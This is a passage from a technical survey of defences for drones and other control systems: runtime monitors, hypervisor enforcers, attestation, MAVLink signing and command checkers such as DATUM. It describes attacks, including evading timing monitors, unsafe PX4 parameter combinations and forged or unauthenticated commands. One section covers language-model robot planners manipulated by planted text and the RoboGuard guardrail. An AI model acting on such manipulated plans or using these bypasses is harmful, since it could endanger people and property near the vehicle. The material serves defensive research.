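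This works only if every command passes through the FPGA before reaching the motors. Mohan and colleagues built a prototype on the same plan. Its primary controller writes each command into a memory area on the FPGA, where the monitor compares it with the backup's command and the state of the machine, then chooses which command to send on. The FPGA also reads the sensors itself and gives the main processor a copy, so a corrupted primary controller can still send a bad command but cannot change the measurements the monitor uses to check it. Many existing machines have no point between controller and actuators where engineers could insert such a chip, so engineers have to plan for it from the start.

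The trusted base consists of the FPGA, the sensors and actuators, and whatever connects them. In the prototype this included an Arduino, a small hobbyist circuit board that relayed sensor readings and motor commands. Mohan and colleagues argue that the FPGA only has to keep the machine safe, so its logic can stay small, and all upgrades go to the primary controller. This is their reply to the objection that the design merely moves the problem from securing a computer to securing an FPGA.

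The main drawback is the weight and power consumption of a second processor. FPGAs often lack circuits for calculating with decimal numbers, so a backup that needs them may have to run on a trusted microcontroller instead. An attacker who can reprogram the FPGA controls the monitor, so Mohan and colleagues recommend disabling reprogramming or using a chip with permanently fixed circuits. The monitor also passes any harmful behaviour that its rules don't cover, such as the damaging changes of motor speed that the Stuxnet worm caused.

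### Timing the controller's code

A monitor that checks only the machine's motion cannot detect malware that is waiting to act. Mohan and colleagues therefore extended System-Level Simplex to also measure how long the primary controller takes to run, and called the result the Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A). Control code for safety-critical machines usually has few branches and no loops of unknown length, so it takes almost the same time in every cycle. Malicious instructions that run alongside it change that time.

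The prototype controlled an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only if a motor keeps moving the cart beneath it. The primary controller ran 50 times a second on an ordinary quad-core Linux computer. It sent a message to the FPGA at the start and end of every run, and further messages while the processor was idle. Timers on the FPGA handed control to the backup if a message came too early or too late. The controller needed only about 5 microseconds out of every 20,000, so without the idle messages, malware could have run in the remaining time while the controller ran normally.

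Mohan and colleagues ran the controller up to a million times to find its normal execution time. After the first few runs in a series of 100,000, most took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a range of about 0.6 µs at the processor's speed of 2.67 GHz. They then simulated an intrusion by inserting a loop that did arithmetic 1, 10 or 100 times. A loop can stand in for malware here because the check depends only on how long the extra code runs. Even the shortest loop pushed the execution time out of the normal range.

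The FPGA took up to 5.7 µs to detect an intrusion, because it waited that long for the end message before it called in the backup. The paper's abstract describes detecting an intrusion "within 0.6 µs", which makes it sound like a reaction time, but 0.6 µs is the width of the normal range of execution times. The measurements support the wording in the introduction, which describes detecting changes in execution time as small as 0.6 µs.

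Even as a measure of sensitivity, 0.6 µs is slightly optimistic. The messages took a varying time to reach the FPGA, so the prototype had to accept any run that appeared to last between 4.6 and 5.7 µs. A run that normally takes 4.9 µs could grow by 0.8 µs, or about 2,100 cycles, and the prototype would still accept it.

In another test, Mohan and colleagues took over the primary controller and applied full voltage in the direction that would topple the pendulum fastest. A monitor without the timing check took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect the attack, and the pendulum stayed up. (The table of results gives 10,000 µs, which is 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 per second take 100.) In the version published in 2013, Mohan and colleagues conclude that the physical check would still protect the pendulum from an attacker who had defeated the timing check. The safety guarantee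 therefore doesn't depend on the timing check, which gives an earlier warning and can expose malware that has not yet done anything to the machine.

An attacker has at least two ways around the timing check. First, the untrusted processor sends the timing messages itself, so malware that takes as long as the original code and sends its messages at the right moments will pass. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with counting instructions, since malware could replay a recorded count. They propose letting the FPGA read the processor's counter directly. Second, the prototype timed only the core that ran the controller. The rest of Linux ran on two other cores, and malware there would not necessarily slow the controller down.

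Each timing message took only 50 nanoseconds of the main processor's time, but making the execution time predictable placed a greater burden on the system. Mohan and colleagues switched off one core and disabled interrupts while the controller ran. Even so, a few runs took much longer than normal because other devices were using the same data connection. Under a strict time limit, each of these slow runs would count as an intrusion and reduce availability. Mohan and colleagues expect fewer such delays on hardware designed for real-time control.

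### Software updates

S3A assumes that safety-critical controllers are rarely updated, that trusted engineers install any new version in person, and that most versions change only a few parameters. This may be true of a power plant, but it is wrong for many vehicles. Carmakers now update cars over mobile networks, and these updates can affect safety-critical functions. Tesla shortened the Model 3's stopping distance this way in 2018. For drones, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, instead assume that the primary controller contains third-party software that needs constant updates, and they treat an update as the attacker's way in.

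Frequent updates weaken the timing check. New control code usually takes a different time to run, so the FPGA needs a new timing profile, and an attacker who controls the update channel could send one that allows time for malware to run. Mohan and colleagues suggest a restricted update that can change the profile but not the monitor's safety rules or the backup. A malicious update could then let malware pass the timing check but could not disable the physical check.

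Updates that change how the vehicle moves are harder to contain. If new brake software lengthens the stopping distance, the monitor needs a new model of the vehicle. The manufacturer must then either call the vehicle in for service or open a remote path into the trusted base.

### Enforcers beneath the operating system

A small drone may have no room for a second processor. *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping everything on one processor and placing a hypervisor beneath the operating system. A hypervisor is software that runs an operating system as its guest and controls which memory and devices the guest can use. The paper's hypervisor, uberXMHF, is small enough that researchers have formally verified its memory isolation. Such verification is impractical for an operating system such as Linux.

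The attacker in this design can control the whole guest, including the core of its operating system. The extended version by de Niz and colleagues lists what that attacker can do: change code, data and the order in which instructions run, and delay, suppress or multiply commands. Earlier systems with verified hypervisors kept trusted and untrusted software completely apart, so an unverified program could have no part in a critical task such as steering. Mixed-trust computing lets it steer and checks the result. In each control period:

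1. The primary controller reads the state of the machine and proposes a command.
2. A "logical enforcer" passes the command if it keeps the machine in the recoverable set, and otherwise substitutes a safe one.
3. If no checked command has reached the hypervisor by a set time E, a "temporal enforcer" issues a default command, such as hover.

The logical enforcer is the monitor, and the temporal enforcer is a very simple backup controller with a timer. The hypervisor stops the guest from altering either of them, but it can't stop the guest from delaying the logical enforcer, which has to wait for the primary controller's command. The temporal enforcer doesn't have to wait, because it runs inside the hypervisor on its own hardware timer, which the guest can't reach.

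De Niz and colleagues calculate the cut-off time as E = D − R, where D is the deadline for the whole task and R is the longest the temporal enforcer could take to finish, including any wait for other trusted tasks. If a drone needs a command every 50 milliseconds and R is 2 milliseconds, the system discards any checked command that arrives after 48 milliseconds. This stops an attacker from holding back a command that was safe when the enforcer checked it and releasing it in the next period, when the drone is somewhere else.

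The default command has to be safe in every recoverable state, because the temporal enforcer does not check the current state. A multirotor drone can meet this requirement if it can brake and hover from anywhere in its recoverable set. A fixed-wing aircraft has no equally simple default. Circling left is safe in open air but not when the fence is close on that side, so the designers would have to shrink the recoverable set until one manoeuvre was safe everywhere in it.

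To test the timing, de Niz and colleagues ran two tasks on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, and deliberately crashed the guest's operating system. The temporal enforcers for both tasks kept running on schedule, but the first default command came almost two periods after the start of the last normal run. This happened because the primary controller usually finishes early in its period, and the temporal enforcer acts at the end of the next one. For a drone with a 50-millisecond period, designers therefore have to include a gap of nearly 100 milliseconds in the reaction delay.

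De Niz and colleagues also applied the design to a drone's mission computer, which sends a new speed and direction to the flight controller every 50 milliseconds. They tested it on real computers with a simulated drone. The logical enforcer kept the drone inside a virtual fence, and the temporal enforcer sent a hover command when the mission software failed. The safeguards handled both temporary and permanent failures of the guest software. The researchers caused these failures themselves and do not report trying to break through the hypervisor, so the argument that the design would withstand an active attacker rests on the formal verification.

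De Niz and colleagues found that the direct overhead was small. The operations they measured took between 5 and 26 µs each on average, and the slowest took 43 µs, less than a thousandth of the drone's 50-millisecond period. Guaranteeing every deadline takes more processor time, because the processor must keep time free for all the temporal enforcers in case they are needed at once. The researchers generated 100,000 random sets of tasks for each setting and calculated how many could meet every deadline. With ten tasks, the share of sets that could do so began to fall once the tasks needed just over 20% of the processor's time. At a fixed load of 80%, almost no set with more than about 115 tasks could meet every deadline.

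The trusted base contains the hypervisor, both enforcers, the code that discards late commands, the start-up process that loads the hypervisor first, and the processor. In the drone demonstration it also contained the flight controller, a second Raspberry Pi running the open-source autopilot PX4. The enforcers checked the speed and direction sent to PX4 but did not control how PX4 then ran the motors, so an attacker who corrupted the autopilot could crash the drone even while the mission computer worked correctly. Full protection would need another check between PX4 and the motors.

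The analysis also covers only one processor core, and the prototype ran with the other three switched off. With several cores running, untrusted code on one can slow down trusted code on another without accessing its memory or taking its processor time.

### Code that starves the backup

Chen and colleagues studied this kind of slowdown, among other attacks. Their design, ContainerDrone, assumes a weaker attacker, who can run any program inside one compartment of the drone's computer but cannot get out. The compartment is a container, a group of programs that Linux separates from everything else. Unlike a virtual machine, a container shares the host's operating system core. The primary controller runs inside the container, and the monitor and the backup run outside it. The attacker aims to cause denial of service by using up so much of a shared resource that the backup misses its deadlines.

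ContainerDrone limits the container's access to the processor, the network and the sensors. The container gets one of the computer's four cores and cannot raise its own priority. It has no internet access, and it can exchange only a limited number of messages with the host. The host reads the sensors and sends copies of the readings to the container, which cannot block the sensors because it has no direct access to them.

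Memory is harder to share safely. Linux can limit how much memory a container uses, but not how fast the container reads and writes it. All four cores fetch data over the same path, and a program on one core can fill that path by reading a large array without pause. Chen and colleagues therefore use MemGuard, an add-on to Linux that counts each core's memory accesses. A core that uses up its budget for one period has to wait until the next.

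Researchers tested the design on a real quadcopter in an indoor laboratory, with cameras tracking its position. The first attack flooded the memory path in mid-flight. Without MemGuard, the drone began to drift at once and soon crashed, but when MemGuard was running it wobbled briefly and then steadied.

The other two attacks tested the monitor, which switches to the backup if the primary controller sends no output for too long or if the drone's tilt or heading is too far from its target. When a malicious program flooded the host with network messages, the drone flew in widening circles until the tilt and heading rule triggered the switch, and then it recovered. When the attacker shut down the primary controller, the monitor detected the loss of output and switched to the backup. None of these flights specifically tested the limits on processor time.

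The flights are good evidence that the defences work against these attacks, but they don't guarantee safety. The monitor has no recoverable set and reacts only after the drone has started to fly badly. It also has no rule about position, so a corrupted primary controller could fly the drone smoothly across its fence. Engineers could add a stronger monitor without changing the resource limits.

The container used almost no processing power, leaving the four cores 95 to 99% idle, about the same as without it. With a virtual machine running, they were 77 to 86% idle. This comparison is of little use for judging uberXMHF because the virtual machine ran on an emulator that imitated a different processor in software, which takes far more processing than running a guest directly.

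The low overhead comes with a very large trusted base, which includes the Linux kernel that the container shares with the host, Docker (the program that manages the container), and everything else running on the host. Chen and colleagues would have preferred a small verified system such as the seL4 kernel, but found no autopilot hardware that worked with one. They also state that they trust Docker's isolation. In 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw in runc, the tool that Docker uses to start containers, which let a malicious container take over its host. Developers fixed that flaw, but another like it could give an attacker control of both the monitor and the backup.

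### Separating a neural network from the safe controller

Isolation is more important with neural networks because they depend on so much other software. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that neural networks usually run on Linux with large frameworks and many outside libraries, all of which an attacker could target. The networks' processing time also varies widely, so they are poorly suited to S3A's timing check.

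Nesti and colleagues split one computer into two virtual machines under a hypervisor called CLARE. The "rich" domain runs Linux and the neural network. The "safe" domain runs the monitor and the backup, and it alone handles the sensors and actuators that the safety check depends on. The attacker may control everything in the rich domain. CLARE also reserves memory bandwidth and splits the processor's cache (its fast temporary memory) between the domains, which limits the kind of slowdown that crashed Chen's drone.

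The design was tested on a rotary inverted pendulum. A small neural network with 769 parameters kept the rod upright while the monitor calculated an instability index, xᵀPx, where x is the pendulum's state and P is a matrix chosen so that the backup can recover every state with an index below 1. If the index reached 1, the backup took over, and when the index fell below 0.1, the network regained control. In one test, the network failed to keep the rod balanced after a strong push, and the backup recovered it.

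Calculating the index took less than 0.4 µs. The round trip to the neural network was much slower, taking between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds over 10,000 measurements. The control period was 4 milliseconds, so the slowest reply arrived with about 0.02 milliseconds to spare. A late reply need not be dangerous, because the monitor also checks whether the network's output is fresh. But late replies do reduce availability, and malware in the rich domain could cause them at will.

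Two design choices that are reasonable for faults leave gaps against an attacker. First, the monitor checks only where the pendulum is now, not where the next command could take it. Nesti and colleagues say that a guarantee requires predicting the effect of the next command. They left this out because computing time was short, their region was conservative, and no command had caused a problem in their experiments. But those commands came from a network trained to balance the rod, and an attacker would look for the most damaging one. Second, the monitor returns control to the network automatically. This makes sense after a push, but it would give a corrupted network another chance to topple the rod each time the backup had steadied it.

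The trusted base depends on the machine. For the pendulum, it was the hypervisor, the hardware and a safe domain with a small real-time operating system. On the wheeled rover that Nesti and colleagues also built, both domains ran Ubuntu Linux because it had the drivers and robotics software they needed. They removed internet access and unnecessary services from the safe domain. This leaves an attacker fewer openings, but the trusted base still includes a full Linux kernel, which must be correct. CLARE can also watch a virtual machine for abnormal behaviour and replace it with a trusted copy, though Nesti and colleagues treat these security features as outside the scope of their study.

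According to the 2026 journal version by Nesti and colleagues, designers accept this complexity because a common alternative, running the neural network and the safety functions on separate computers, duplicates hardware. Small vehicles often lack the space, power and weight capacity for it.

### Proving which code is running

Isolation protects the monitor and the backup only if they were intact to begin with. Someone could have altered them in a workshop or through the update channel that delivers legitimate software. Attestation gives another computer proof that the running code is the intended code.

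In a typical scheme, trusted hardware calculates a fingerprint of each program as it loads, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. To check the fingerprints, a ground station sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs it with the fingerprints, using a secret key that ordinary software cannot read. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. The ground station could then refuse takeoff unless the fingerprints of the hypervisor, monitor, backup and stored fence all matched the expected values.

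Pioneer, an earlier system that Mohan and colleagues compare with S3A, uses timing to obtain similar proof from an untrusted computer. The untrusted computer calculates a checksum with code written so that any malicious change slows it down, and the computer that requested the proof times the response. S3A also relies on timing, but it checks the controller in every cycle.

Attestation works well against an attacker who replaces the monitor's stored code before the drone starts, because the fingerprint will be wrong. It is much weaker against one who exploits a bug in the approved monitor during flight, because that attacker can change the program's data or the order in which its instructions run without affecting the fingerprint taken at start-up. Taking the fingerprint again during flight catches some changes to the code but not a false value in the monitor's working memory. Protection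 against these in-flight attacks has to come from isolation and from a monitor simple enough to verify.

Attestation also can't show that the intended code is harmless. If an attacker inserts malicious instructions into the primary controller before the manufacturer approves it, the fingerprint will match, but runtime assurance still applies. A failed check on the monitor or the backup is more serious than one on the primary controller. On the ground, the operator can keep the drone from taking off, but in the air, the software that failed the check may be the only software that can land it.

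## How can a vehicle check the commands it receives?

Isolation and attestation protect the software on board, but a drone also takes orders from outside, and an intact autopilot can carry out a harmful order perfectly. Command verification means checking a command's sender, form, values and likely consequences before the vehicle acts on it. A full check has six steps:

1. Sender: the command must come from someone entitled to give it.
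2. Form: it must be a complete message of a known type.
3. Values: every number in it must be within its permitted range.
4. Preconditions: the drone must be in a state in which the command is safe. A command to stop the motors is fine on the ground and disastrous in the air.
5. Order: the command must fit the messages that came before it.
6. Consequences: carrying it out must not take the drone out of its recoverable set.

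Checking the sender, form and values takes only the message, a key and a table of limits. Checking preconditions and consequences also requires sensor data, because they depend on what the drone is doing. Checking the order of commands requires a record of earlier messages.

### What a signature proves

MAVLink, a widely used protocol for messages between drones and ground stations, has no authentication by default, which users find convenient during development and testing. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that on an unsecured link, any device that can reach the vehicle can upload a mission, change any flight parameter, open a command shell or terminate the flight. The US National Vulnerability Database published this weakness in March 2026 as *CVE-2026-1579*, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed an advisory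 on PX4 the same day.

The remedy that PX4 ships is message signing. It took a long time to arrive: in *Message Signing In PX4*, a forum thread, a user called John pointed to a proposed implementation that had been waiting since 2021. As MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains, the sender and receiver share a secret key of 32 bytes, and the sender attaches to each message

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link number + timestamp),

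where + means "joined end to end". SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length number, and nobody knows a practical way to predict its output without the whole input. An attacker without the key would have to guess the 48 bits, with a chance of about one in 280 trillion per attempt. The timestamp must be later than the last one from the same sender on the same link, so the drone rejects a recording of an earlier message.

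A valid signature therefore proves that a device with the key produced the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not which device produced it. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that the ground station, the autopilot and any onboard computer, camera or gimbal all share one key, so each can sign messages as any of the others. An attacker who takes over the camera could then send commands as the ground station. A signature also does not show that the operator is honest or that the ground station is free of malware.

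Signing also has gaps, for practical reasons. PX4 accepts two kinds of unsigned message on every link: heartbeats, which announce that a device is present, and radio status reports. OWASP's *Drone Security Cheat Sheet* therefore advises treating a heartbeat as a sign of life, never as authorisation. Because many traffic receivers cannot sign messages, PX4 also accepts unsigned collision warnings and reports of nearby aircraft, but only on a link configured for such a receiver. Someone who could transmit on that link could make the drone avoid aircraft that don't exist.

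A drone is also vulnerable before it has its first key, because it has nothing to check messages against. Anyone who can reach it can install a key and lock out the owner. Integrators therefore need to install the first key over a trusted connection before exposing the drone to an untrusted one.

Restarts can weaken the protection against replayed messages. MAVLink recommends saving the current timestamp at least once a minute. PX4 saves it when someone installs a key and when the system shuts down properly, but most people switch a drone off by pulling the battery. The drone may then start up with a timestamp from months ago, and until it learns the correct time, messages recorded on a more recent flight could appear new.

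An encrypted radio link or a virtual private network can replace signing or supplement it. According to PX4, these can use standard, reviewed cryptography, whereas nobody has audited PX4's own implementation of signing. They also hide the contents of messages, which signing leaves readable. But an encrypted link does not stop an authorised operator from sending a harmful command.

### Three commands that pass the usual checks

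A stealthy command is authenticated and well formed but harmful in the current situation. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds, using faults that others had found in PX4 and ArduPilot, another widely used open-source autopilot. The paper assumes that the attacker, who might be a disgruntled employee, controls the ground station, so every command carries a valid signature.

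The first case concerns settings that are each legal and together unstable. PX4 lets the ground station change about 200 parameters during operation. Four of them govern how the drone pitches, meaning how it tips its nose up or down:

| Setting | Default | Highest permitted value |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch gain (how strongly the drone corrects its angle) | 6.5 | 12 |
| Pitch rate gain (how strongly it corrects its turning speed) | 0.15 | 0.6 |
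| Pitch rate feedforward (how much it anticipates the correction) | 0 | no limit |
| Maximum pitch rate | 220°/s | 1,800°/s |

PX4 checks each control parameter against its own limit but does not check the combination. When the pitch gain and the feedforward were both high, a pitch rate of 221 degrees per second, only one degree per second above the default maximum, was enough to crash the drone. Kim, Kim and colleagues, who discovered this in *RVFUZZER*, call missing or incorrect checks on control parameters "input validation bugs". A dangerous change to these parameters is hard to notice because the drone can fly normally until a gust of wind requires a sharp correction.

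In the second case, the attacker releases the parachute while the drone is climbing. ArduPilot's documentation lists four conditions for a safe release: the motors are armed, and the drone is not gaining altitude, is above a set minimum altitude, and is not in either of two flight modes meant for aerobatics. Earlier tests had shown that ArduPilot did not enforce these conditions. Limiting the command's values cannot separate safe releases from unsafe ones, because the same command can be harmless or even lifesaving at one moment and wreck the drone at another.

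The third case began as an accident. After a mission upload failed, the pilot sent a second mission. The drone started on it, then suddenly switched to waypoints from the first, which had remained in a buffer. Amorim and colleagues say this happened because the autopilot accepted more waypoints than the ground station had announced, though their other papers say it accepted fewer. On either account, the autopilot failed to enforce the agreed number. An attacker could exploit this to send a drone into airspace outside its current mission, or to alter its geofence, which the ground station uploads in the same way.

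A monitor that looks for abnormal motion would have trouble detecting a drone that is following the wrong waypoints, because the drone can still fly smoothly. Kim, Ozmen and colleagues found in *PGPATCH* that most bugs in popular control software for robotic vehicles are logic bugs of this kind, which don't crash the software but can send the vehicle somewhere it shouldn't go, such as into the ground.

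### DATUM

MAVLink's machine-readable specification lists the fields of each message but not the rules for using it, many of which exist only in documentation written for people. In *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) turn such rules into automatic checks on live traffic. Their tool, DATUM, sits between the ground station and the autopilot and compares each message with a written protocol.

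The title's "session types" are a formal notation for who may send what to whom, and in which order. "Refined" types add conditions on the values. DATUM's rules for uploading a mission work roughly as follows:

1. The ground station announces N items, where N is at least 1 and below a fixed limit.
2. The drone asks for item c, starting with c = 0.
3. The ground station sends item c, and c increases by one.
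4. The drone and the ground station repeat the exchange until c = N. Only then may the drone confirm success, though it may report an error earlier.

Any message that breaks the pattern fails the check, including a repeated item, a missing item or a confirmation that comes too soon. The check covers the messages exchanged but not the autopilot's memory, so DATUM would not detect the problem if the autopilot kept old waypoints after an upload that followed every rule.

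The same notation can express the other two cases. For the parachute, the rule attaches ArduPilot's documented conditions to the release command, and DATUM looks up the drone's current mode, altitude and vertical speed. For the pitch settings, the permitted maximum pitch rate depends on the current values of the other parameters. The order of commands matters here too, so changing any of the four settings has to trigger the check. If only a change to the maximum rate triggered it, an attacker could set that rate first and raise the gains afterwards.

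DATUM lets an operator add a rule without waiting for the autopilot's developers to fix a bug. This helps because, as Amorim and colleagues note, developers often don't regard such faults as problems and patch few of them. In a simulation with 100 waypoints, DATUM raised the average delay per message from 29.6 to 56.7 microseconds on ArduPilot and from 21.0 to 57.7 microseconds on PX4. This delay is negligible, since a message typically takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to travel between ground station and drone. However, DATUM also needed almost 14 megabytes of memory, which is more than the small processors in many flight controllers have available.

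*From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) presents Platum, a successor to DATUM that translates the rules into a compact C program. The program needs only a few hundred bytes for its own data and avoids the automatic memory management of DATUM's programming language, which can pause a program at unpredictable moments. A checker that feeds commands to a drone should have a firm upper limit on its delay, for the same reason that a monitor should.

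Platum took about 4 microseconds longer per message than a proxy that only forwarded traffic. The paper also claims a fourfold improvement in total delay over DATUM, but this figure is less reliable because it compares new measurements on an Apple M4 computer with DATUM's published results from an Intel machine. So far, Platum covers only mission uploads. The paper leaves to future work a proof that the C program accepts only the message sequences its rules permit, so the check still relies on the translator being correct.

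### Keeping the network software from going around the checker

DATUM does not protect the autopilot if a command can reach it by another route. A drone's wireless software is large and usually runs on Linux, and an attacker who gained administrator rights through a flaw in it could send packets straight to the autopilot. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim and colleagues address this by combining DATUM with the isolation approach of HACMS, an earlier US military research programme. They assume an attacker who can control both the ground station and the drone's network software. Both defences are needed because isolation does not block well-formed harmful commands, and without isolation DATUM can be bypassed.

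The design puts the network software in a virtual machine, separated from the flight control software and DATUM by the seL4 kernel, whose isolation researchers have formally proved. The two sides share one area of memory. The network software decodes each incoming message and writes it there, and a program on the flight control side picks it up for checking. A compromised network stack can write anything to the shared memory, but it cannot access the autopilot's own memory or skip the check.

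Corrupted network software can still discard or delay messages, which reduces availability, and it can forge commands that satisfy every rule. To prevent forgery, the protected side would also have to check the commands' signatures, using a key that the network software cannot read.

Amorim and colleagues tested the design entirely in software. They ran ArduPilot and PX4 with simulated aircraft in virtual machines, on a circuit of 25 waypoints, and the autopilots processed between 5,000 and 10,000 messages in each set-up. The average delay per message and the memory use were:

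| Set-up | ArduPilot delay | PX4 delay | ArduPilot memory | PX4 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux alone | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms | 39 MB | 90 MB |
| With isolation | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms | 71 MB | 121 MB |
| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 85 MB | 135 MB |

DATUM itself accounts for only about a quarter of a millisecond of the delay. Isolation made PX4's delay almost seven times as long, mainly because the two sides keep checking the shared memory instead of waiting for a signal. For ArduPilot, the increase is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Even PX4's extra 5.9 milliseconds matter little in flight, because a drone moving at 10 m/s covers about 6 centimetres in that time.

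The evidence on security is weaker. The researchers sent DATUM the messages from all three attacks, and it detected each one. This confirms that the rules work against the attacks the researchers wrote them for, but it doesn't show how well DATUM would handle other attacks. The researchers also did not report trying to break through the isolation, so the case for it depends on seL4's proof and a correct configuration.

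The design also assumes that the flight control software is uncompromised. Malware inside the autopilot could drive the motors directly while the traffic DATUM monitors looked ordinary. Stopping that malware would require another check between the autopilot and the motors, as with the PX4 autopilot in mixed-trust computing.

### Predicting what a command will do

Checking a command against a rule works only if someone has thought of the rule. The last of the six steps doesn't need such a rule because it predicts where the command would take the machine. The logical enforcer in mixed-trust computing works this way, passing a safe command and replacing an unsafe one. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niz, Andersson and Moreno apply the method to a drone inside a rectangular fence, where the prediction becomes a distance check. The enforcer steps in when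 the drone's distance to any side is no more than the farthest it can travel in one control period plus the farthest it can drift after the enforcer orders it to turn back.

De Niz and colleagues tried this with a small Parrot drone in a laboratory. A person steered it with a game controller, six cameras tracked its position, and the enforcer ran on a laptop. They point out that the person's commands were as unpredictable as those of a machine learning algorithm. The enforcer evaluated each command with Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, and the researchers never found a guaranteed limit on how long Z3 would take. Checking commands this thoroughly can therefore cause delays. When Z3 took too long, the temporal enforcer ordered a hover, which kept the drone inside the fence.

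An enforcer would stop an unanticipated command if the predicted motion crossed the fence, but it would help less with the three stealthy cases. A drone with leftover waypoints could follow the wrong route while staying inside the fence. An enforcer that checks only movement commands would ignore the parachute command, and it would need a model of how the drone moves once the parachute opens to judge that command properly.

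The pitch settings are harder still to check. Changing them causes no motion, so a prediction over one control period reveals no problem. But the change affects how the drone responds to every later command, including the enforcer's own commands if they pass through the same flight controller. The recoverable set computed for the old settings may then be too large. Keeping the enforcer's model valid requires a rule about which settings are compatible.

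Engineers can also change the plant so that a false command cannot do serious damage. *Provable Adversarial Safety in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) does this for a popular industrial security testbed. In its mathematical model of the original testbed, an attacker who controlled a single actuator could make the process unsafe. The paper proves that, once the control system is modified, no sequence of false commands to any one actuator can do so.

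This guarantee is stronger than DATUM's because it holds for arbitrary commands, whether or not anyone recognises them as false. It is also narrower, because the proof covers one actuator at a time, while someone who has taken over a ground station or a central controller can usually command several at once.

### Plans from a language model

Some robots now use a large language model to turn an instruction such as "fetch the toolbox" into a series of actions. Someone can manipulate the model into planning something harmful, either through its instructions or through text it reads while working. The resulting commands come from an authorised source in the correct format, as a disgruntled ground station operator's would, so everything in this section about stealthy commands applies to them.

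The existing checks, including enforcers, still apply. But people give such robots open-ended tasks in places that no engineer has mapped, and many of the dangers are hard to write as an inequality. For example, an enforcer cannot apply the rule "do not block an emergency exit" until something has identified the exits.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, a layer that checks plans before the robot carries them out. The system's designer writes general safety rules in ordinary language before deployment. A "safety reasoning module" then interprets these rules for the robot's surroundings. For example, a rule against endangering people might become a ban on entering a room where someone is working. A "control synthesis module" then produces a plan that complies with the interpreted rules. RoboGuard's developers wanted it to work with any language-model planner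 and to leave the robot's abilities intact when the robot is not under attack.

The remaining risk lies mainly in the first stage, where the reasoning module turns a sentence into a precise rule. This takes judgement about language and the scene, and a mistake produces a plan that complies with the wrong rule. Once the rule is precise, software can rigorously check a plan against it in the second stage. The reasoning module is therefore part of the trusted base, although it is much harder to verify than a distance check. It also has to be separate from anything the attacker can influence. If the text that manipulated the planner could also reach the reasoning module, or if the robot's map left out the person in the room, the second stage would enforce a faulty rule.

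Keeping both kinds of protection makes sense for a drone. A layer like RoboGuard can handle rules that depend on meaning, while a simple enforcer below it keeps the drone inside the fence and away from obstacles even if the upper layer's interpretation fails.

### Who writes the rules?

The protocol's developers, the autopilot's developers, the company that builds the drone and the operator could each write the rules for commands, and each could reasonably expect another to do it. PX4 makes the integrator, the company that assembles the finished vehicle, responsible for securing the communication links. DATUM lets operators add rules themselves, but they need to know which combinations of settings are dangerous, and learning this often takes specialists months of testing.

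The number of known faults suggests that a short list of rules would miss many of them. *ConTest*, a study of an automated testing tool, reports 253 input validation bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, 58 of them previously unknown. One rule may cover several bugs, and some bugs may not be useful to an attacker. But three worked examples cover very little of a protocol with more than 300 commands, and a command that no rule mentions passes the check.

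Rules can also be wrong. The formula in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* sets the limit for the maximum pitch rate n as

n ≤ (m₁ × pitch gain) × (m₂ × pitch rate gain) × (m₃ × feedforward),

where m₁, m₂ and m₃ are weights that engineers find by testing. The default feedforward is zero, so the right-hand side is zero too, and the rule would reject every positive pitch rate on a drone with factory settings. With positive weights and a positive feedforward, the limit rises as the gains rise, although the danger arises when high gains meet a high pitch rate. The formula is best read as an illustration of the kind of rule that DATUM can enforce.

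The parachute rule in the first DATUM paper contains a similar error. The text requires the drone to be above the minimum altitude, but the printed formula requires it to be at or below it. A checker that applied the formula would reject the parachute command when the parachute could save the drone and allow it when the drone was too low.

Formal tools do not catch such mistakes on their own. Before generating any code, Platum checks that no two branches of the protocol have the same label, that every loop contains a message, that the protocol cannot get stuck, and that every step leads to a defined state. A rule with a reversed inequality passes all four checks. To find the error, someone has to compare the rule with the behaviour of a real or simulated drone, ideally using legitimate commands as well as attacks.

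Even a correct rule can block a useful command. Amorim and colleagues note that a skilled pilot might deliberately release the parachute outside the documented conditions to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. They accept this limitation because the rule also protects against unskilled pilots, and an operator can loosen it from the ground station. But an attacker at the ground station may be able to loosen it too.

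Operators can rely less on a complete list of forbidden commands if the drone rejects every command that its current task does not require. A delivery drone in flight may need to accept a new destination, an order to return and an order to land, but it rarely needs new pitch settings. PX4 already applies this approach to its signing key, rejecting any change while the vehicle is armed. A short list of permitted commands is easier to review than a long list of forbidden ones, though it makes the drone less adaptable in an unforeseen emergency. Permitted commands still need checks, since an order to land can be harmful above a motorway.

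Monitoring how the vehicle behaves after it receives a command can catch some of the bad commands that the checks miss. In *START*, Leach, Timperley and colleagues describe a system that compares a drone's progress with a statistical model of its mission, including how it should approach and leave each waypoint. This comparison would probably flag a drone that turned toward a waypoint from an earlier mission, even if every command had looked legitimate. Hijacked software can report false positions to the ground, so START also monitors a few important variables and function calls inside the autopilot.

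Leach and colleagues designed START mainly against messages that take over the autopilot by corrupting its memory, and combined the monitoring with hardened software and automatic repair. In simulation, the whole system defeated 12 of 14 attack scenarios that a separate team had devised. But after detecting an attack, the drone circles or hovers for about ten minutes while the system looks for a repair, and this wait uses roughly two thirds of a consumer drone's battery life.

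## Do duplicate controllers and restarts help against malicious code?

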